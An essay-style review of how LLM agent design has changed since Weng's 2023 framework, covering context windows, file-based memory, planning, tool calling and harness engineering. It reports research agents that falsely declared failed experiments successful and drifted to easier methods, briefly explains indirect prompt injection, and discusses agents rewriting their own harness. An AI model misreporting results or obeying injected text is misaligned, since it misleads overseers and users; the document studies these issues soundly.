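Context windows are far larger now than in June 2023, when the standard version of GPT-3.5 took about 4,000 tokens (which is why AutoGPT had a word limit) and the standard GPT-4 took about 8,000. Anthropic's Claude was an exception, at 100,000. In *You don't need long context* (2026), Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues compare windows ranging from 200,000 tokens to GPT 5.6 Sol's 1.05 million. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives that model's window as a million tokens, more than the roughly 750,000 in *War and Peace*.

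Models don't use all this space equally well. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens. The strongest were nearly perfect at recalling answers that appeared in the text, but much worse at tracking changes, such as which cup hides a ball after many swaps. On this and two similar tasks, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the other leading models tested often did no better than naive guessing strategies. An agent needs to track changes to know what state its files are in after many edits. However, the researchers told the models not to rely on code, while a real agent could write a short script to follow the cups or reopen the file.

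Models can have trouble with much shorter texts. In *General Decision Models* (2026), three models answered questions about texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and all three used evidence from the middle of the text least.

Studies of working agents disagree about how much a large window helps. Belcak and colleagues found that agents lost little or no accuracy when the program frequently compacted their history to keep contexts at roughly 16,000 to 50,000 tokens. They also calculated that three open models cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much per generated token with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. *EdgeBench* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks for 12 hours with the same external files and either a 200,000-token or a million-token window. The agent scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher at the end. The gap should have widened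 if the agent had been losing more and more of the history with the smaller window. A large window therefore seems to help somewhat, but capacity is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023. Cost and the model's ability to use what is in its window are now bigger constraints.

### Notes in ordinary files

Many agents now keep their long-term memory in text files. AutoGPT could already do this, but Weng's 2023 definition of long-term memory emphasised vector stores. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026) lists three design patterns for the software around a model, one of which is using the file system as persistent memory.

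The habit of saving background for an agent in files came partly from users. Kim (2026), in *You've Been Doing Harness Engineering All Along*, recalls that programmers who were tired of retyping the same background into chatbots saved it in a file for each project. By the summer of 2025 this had become a convention, with file names such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. Such a file can include instructions for running a project's tests, which give the agent a written form of the procedural memory missing from Weng's analogy.

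Files are a practical place for an agent to keep notes. A coding agent already has commands for reading and writing them, and people can open the notes and correct them. Searching them requires no embeddings and no index that goes out of date after an edit. The command grep, for example, prints every line containing a given string. This works well for a function name or an error code, where an embedding search may return something that is only similar. The agent can then read the surrounding lines. It may have to try several words, because a search for "lamp" will miss a note that mentions only "bicycle lights".

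How much an agent gains from notes depends on the model that writes and reads them. When Anthropic had its models play the card game *Slay the Spire*, access to memory files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Files also take up context once the agent opens them. In *Fragments* (2026), notes from a software developers' retreat, one participant keeps the agents.md file under 200 lines so that the model focuses on the right things.

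Vector stores remain useful when the wording is unpredictable. The agent system in *M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) saves each finished task in a vector database under its description and finds similar tasks by cosine similarity. It then gives the model two past successes and one failure to draw on. A text search would likely miss some similar tasks, since two descriptions of much the same task may share hardly any words.

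## How widely is the framing used, and does it still describe agents in 2026?

Many programmers have met Weng's post as sample text for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a set of documents and adds the best matches to the model's prompt. LangChain, a company that makes software for building LLM applications, uses the post in its tutorial *Build a Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) App*. The tutorial's code downloads the post, cuts its 43,131 characters into 66 overlapping chunks, saves an embedding of each in a vector store and runs the query "What is Task Decomposition?" TruLens' *LangChain Quickstart* loads the same page with almost the same code.

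In LangChain's current JavaScript version, an agent decides when to search and retrieves two chunks each time. The sample question asks for the standard method of task decomposition and then for its common extensions. In two searches, the agent retrieved the same passage on decomposition twice, along with the GPT-Engineer instruction that begins "Think step by step" and a remark about who supplies tools.

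These tutorials made the post familiar, but any article of similar length would have served their purpose. The older one said the post was too long for many context windows. At about four characters per token, the post is roughly 11,000 tokens long. That was more than the standard GPT-4 could process when Weng wrote it, but it is about 1% of a million-token window. LangChain's current Python guide uses the company's own documentation instead of the post. Its agent saves the retrieved passages to files, and helper agents read them.

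*Lecture 10*, from a language processing course at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, teaches Weng's diagram and introduces it as "a famous picture". *LLM Agents, Agent Memories, and Harness Technology* (Han, 2026) defines an agent as a system whose central LLM coordinates reasoning, tool use, memory and actions. This matches Weng's diagram, except that it lists reasoning instead of planning. Research surveys use similar lists. According to *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), academia and industry consistently treat planning, tool use and memory as the core capabilities of agentic AI. These lists may not come from Weng, since AI researchers had already worked on planning and memory for decades.

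People often shorten the framework to the equation "agent = LLM + memory + planning + tools". The equation isn't in the 2023 post, and it is unclear who first wrote it, but it looks like a transcription of the diagram. In July 2026, Weng quoted a version that adds "action" and so matches all four elements of the diagram. She attributed it to "early agent frameworks".

The diagram is easy to teach from because almost any paper on agents fits somewhere in it. Weng puts Chain of Hindsight, a way of training models, under the same heading as an agent's notes to itself. Because the diagram is so accommodating, its popularity is weak evidence that its division of an agent into components is right. A better test is whether the components help explain why agents fail, and Weng's own list of weaknesses is a good place to start.

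### Planning over long tasks

Larger context windows have eased the first weakness on that list. Agents have also improved a lot at the second, long-term planning. The *EdgeBench* runs lasted 12 hours, and Weng wrote in 2026 that coding agents had already raised engineers' daily productivity and could often complete the task at hand. She was less sure that they protect the long-term health of a codebase that hundreds of people maintain.

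Research is harder to plan than most coding. Trehan and Chopra (2026), whose experiment Weng summarises, tested whether LLMs could take an idea all the way to a finished paper. The agents had basic tools for searching and for reading, writing and listing files. Human experts chose four ideas to run through the full process, and only one became a paper. Several kinds of failure recurred:

- When a method became difficult to implement, the model drifted towards a simpler and more common one.
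- The model lost important details over long projects unless it wrote them to files.
- It declared success after noisy or failed experiments.
- It misjudged how hard something would be to build, or which comparisons mattered.

The drift is almost the reverse of the problem Weng described in 2023, that LLMs struggle to change a plan after an unexpected error. These agents changed their plans too readily and ended up testing a different idea. The false declarations of success are probably worse, because an agent that has judged an experiment successful has no reason to replan. But the paper covers only a handful of attempts with very little supporting software, and it dates from January 2026, so it provides little evidence about the models released since.

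Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 private tasks across 24 areas of law, gives a broader measure. Latent Space's *Lilian Weng summarizes 35 papers on Harness Engineering for RSI* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 ranked first in July 2026, meeting every requirement on 14.2% of the tasks (17 of 120). Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 each did so on 7.5%. The models met many individual requirements but seldom all of them. This standard is demanding, since an agent that met each of 30 independent requirements 95% of the time would meet all 30 on only about 21% of tasks. The scores therefore show that agents often leave a long job slightly wrong or incomplete, though not necessarily because they planned it badly.

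### From parsing text to calling tools

The third weakness Weng listed was the use of natural language between the model and other software. AutoGPT had to find and parse a JSON object in the model's reply, which could fail. Three changes since then have removed most of that work.

With function calling, the developer describes each tool to the model in advance, including its name and the type of every argument. For example, one search tool in LangChain's tutorial takes a text query and a section of the post, which must be "beginning", "middle" or "end". The model requests a tool call in a separate, structured part of its reply.

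With schema-constrained output, the surrounding software goes further and rules out, as the model generates a request, every token that would break the required format, such as a stray comma. After the field name "section", for example, the model can write only one of the three permitted values.

Shared protocols connect agents to tools. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. A company can describe its tool once, in a standard form, and any compatible agent can then use it. By July 2026, as Latent Space reported, Google had added remote MCP servers to its managed agents, and the database company Weaviate had an MCP server that let an operator switch write access on or off while it was running.

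A correctly formatted request can still be wrong. In *Language agents*, Su (2023) gives the example of an agent that mishears "Sara" as "Satya" and invites the chief executive to a meeting, a request that would pass any schema that asks for a name. Su therefore separates tools that only read, such as a calculator, from those that change something, and suggests that the agent ask the user before using the second kind. However, frequent requests for confirmation become a burden.

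Formatting errors also still occur where no schema constrains the output. In experiments reported in *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), MiniMax M2.5 labelled image references "image" when the tool expected "image_url". *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists related problems, such as an editing tool that rejects the format of a model's patch, or a command that runs in the wrong folder because the previous command's location was lost.

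The most serious remaining problem is indirect prompt injection, in which a retrieved web page or document contains text that looks like instructions. The model reads this text in the same context window as the developer's real instructions. LangChain's Python guide tells the model to treat retrieved text as data, but warns that no wording or separator fully prevents the attack. Better parsing can't fix the problem either, since the malicious text may be well formed.

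### Other ways to describe an agent

Two surveys that came out within three months of Weng's post divided agents differently. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Large Language Model based Autonomous Agents*, used profile, memory, planning and action. Weng's list has no place for the profile, which is the role the agent plays, though in the simulated town of *Generative Agents* a paragraph about each character shaped everything it did. Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, used brain, perception and action. Weng's list also leaves out perception, which looks like the more important omission now that agents operate ordinary computer programs from screenshots. Sang and colleagues note that a small error in reading the screen can cascade and make the whole task fail, and it would be odd to call that a failure of planning,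 memory or tool use.

Su objected that such lists miss what was new. AI researchers had built agents since the field began, and Su thought the fundamental change was that the latest ones use language both to communicate and to think. This explains how an agent gets from one step to the next, which the list of components takes for granted. An agent can fetch sleep records from a database, average them in Python and draw a chart because it can describe each result to itself in words and work out what to do next. Earlier systems needed a programmer to connect those steps.

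Su also criticised Weng's comparison with human memory. Su argued that in-context learning is closer to working memory, because the model reasons over what is in the context as well as holding it there. Human long-term memory is highly interconnected, and in that respect the model's weights resemble it more than a vector store does. Su proposed counting both as long-term memory, with the weights holding skills and general knowledge and the store holding recent facts and the agent's own experiences. This fills the gap Weng left for procedural memory, though Su's emphasis on language gives developers much less guidance about what to build.

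Developers have tended to prefer a shorter definition, in which an agent is an LLM that uses tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Willison (2025) settled on this definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, after collecting 211 definitions on Twitter and using Gemini to sort them into 13 groups. The goal, which can come from the user or another agent, gives the loop a stopping condition. Long-term memory doesn't need a separate component, because developers can add it as more tools, as they already do in agents that keep notes in files.

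This definition describes how the program runs better than Weng's list does, and someone could write a basic agent from it in an afternoon. It is less useful for diagnosis. AutoGPT ran tools in a loop to achieve a goal, and modern coding agents do the same, so the definition doesn't explain why the coding agents are so much more reliable.

Sang and colleagues think the answer lies in training. They call the older design "pipeline-based" and the newer one "model-native", and define the difference in terms of a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions. Let π_θ be the policy of a model with weights θ. In a pipeline-based agent, outside software shapes the model's output into an action a:

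a = f_pipeline(π_θ)

In a model-native agent, the agent's policy is the model's policy:

π_agent ≡ π_θ

They class LLM+P, chain of thought, Tree of Thoughts and ReAct as pipeline methods, so most of the planning techniques Weng covered belong to the older design. Since Weng's post, OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to reason and plan before answering, and its o3 model to decide when to call tools. Reinforcement learning lets developers reward a successful result without writing out every correct step, which would be very expensive for a task such as a research report.

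The argument is convincing for planning, fairly convincing for tool use, and weaker for memory. MemAct trains a model to manage its own context, and MemoryLLM keeps updating a set of memory tokens inside the model, but agents in practical use still rely heavily on files and databases. The survey has separate chapters on planning, tool use and memory, so Weng's headings evidently still work as names for what an agent must be able to do, even if they no longer correspond to separate pieces of software.

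### How much the software around the model matters

If the agent's policy were really identical to the model's, changing the software around it would make no difference. It makes a large one. Engineers now call this software the harness, and *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) defines a coding agent as the model plus everything built around it. Shah and Kathrotia divide the harness into four parts:

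- context and state, which decides what the model sees;
- agent control, which limits turns, breaks loops and delegates work;
- the action interface, which runs the model's requests;
- verification and recovery, which runs tests before the agent may stop.

Memory and tool use map onto this fairly well. The model now does most of the planning, with some help from agent control. Reflection has changed the most. AutoGPT asked the model to criticise itself, while a modern harness can run the tests and send back the failures. Shah and Kathrotia also report that when the same model runs in different commercial harnesses, its most common failures, such as stopping before it has tested its work, depend more on the harness than on the model family. The number of tokens used per solved task can vary tenfold.

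*Self-Harness* isolates the harness's effect by keeping the model fixed. Zhang and colleagues began with a minimal harness, with only a short prompt and tools for files and shell commands. The model then improved the harness in rounds.

1. The agent attempts a set of "held-in" tasks, and the evaluation system groups its failures by cause.
2. The same model reads these groups and proposes several small edits to the harness.
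3. The system tests each edit on the held-in tasks and on "held-out" tasks whose records the model never sees.
4. It accepts an edit only if neither score falls and at least one rises. In symbols, Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_ho ≥ 0 and max(Δ_in, Δ_ho) > 0, where each Δ is the change in tasks passed. It then merges the accepted edits and starts the next round.

The three benchmarks tested agents on command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) and tasks across simulated apps (AppWorld). The table gives the share of attempts that passed, before and after.

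| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2% → 53.9% | 46.0% → 52.5% | 48.6% → 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0% → 36.7% | 19.5% → 41.5% | 22.5% → 52.2% |
| GLM-5 | 46.1% → 57.0% | 52.0% → 55.5% | 44.4% → 85.0% |

One of Qwen's tasks shows where the gains came from. Under the original harness, the agent wrote the required script, ran into errors while editing it, deleted the file and stopped. Under the revised harness, a tool error triggered a reminder to create whatever was missing, and the agent rewrote the script, fixed it and checked the output. The reminder took a few lines of software and supplied much of the adjustment to errors that Weng had found lacking in LLMs.

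The size of the gains should be treated with some caution. A minimal harness leaves plenty of room for improvement, so a mature commercial product would probably gain less. The held-out tasks were also used to help choose which edits to keep, which makes them a weaker test than tasks set aside until the end. The samples are small too. The Terminal-Bench percentages imply 21 held-out tasks with two attempts each, so MiniMax's jump from 40.5% to 61.9% amounts to nine more successful attempts. The improvement in all nine combinations is more persuasive than any single figure, as is a similar result in Weng's 2026 survey. There, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which an agent rewrites its own harness code, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50%.

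Shah and Kathrotia say that success depends as much on the harness as on the model's weights. The *Self-Harness* scores support this only in part. The harness matters a great deal, but a better one didn't always make up for a weaker model. On AppWorld, Qwen scored 52.2% with its improved harness, beating GLM-5's 44.4% with the minimal one. On the other two benchmarks, Qwen's improved scores were still below both other models' starting scores.

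### Weng's revision

Weng reached a similar view in July 2026. She wrote that the layer between a raw model and the real world seems to be as important as the model's raw intelligence, and compared a harness to an operating system, which hides complicated machinery behind a simple interface. Against the formula of early agent frameworks, she set four additions:

- **Workflow design** covers the loop itself: plan, act, test, improve and repeat, with questions to the user where needed. AutoGPT had a loop but no requirement to test anything.
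- **Evaluation** gives the agent evidence about its work from outside its own judgement.
- **Permission controls** limit what it may do. AutoGPT's prompt offered a command for deleting files alongside one for reading them.
- **Persistent state management** keeps logs, code changes and error records in files, so that the agent can resume after an interruption.

These additions fill the most obvious gaps in the 2023 list. They also make it a different kind of description, because the original items were abilities, several of which the model now has, while most of the new ones are things an engineer must build.

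Weng thought models might eventually absorb many harness improvements, while the interface to outside context and tools should remain. She compared this to prompt engineering, where tricks of wording became less important as models improved, but people still have to state their goals and constraints. The *Self-Harness* edits fit this prediction quite well. The seven that Zhang and colleagues show for MiniMax and Qwen all add advice to the prompt, such as not to repeat a failed command or to create the output file early, and a better-trained model might not need that advice.

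Shah and Kathrotia give a reason to doubt that models will absorb much of the harness. They write that extra structure mainly compensates for weaker models on short tasks, but helps strong models finish long tasks they could not complete alone. If that pattern holds, better models will make some parts of the harness unnecessary, but people will also give them longer tasks that require new parts.

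Permission controls are the least suitable part to absorb into the model, because they are meant to work when the model's judgement fails. Weng was uneasy about letting a program edit the system that governs it, and wanted permissions and security to stay outside any loop in which an agent improves its own harness.
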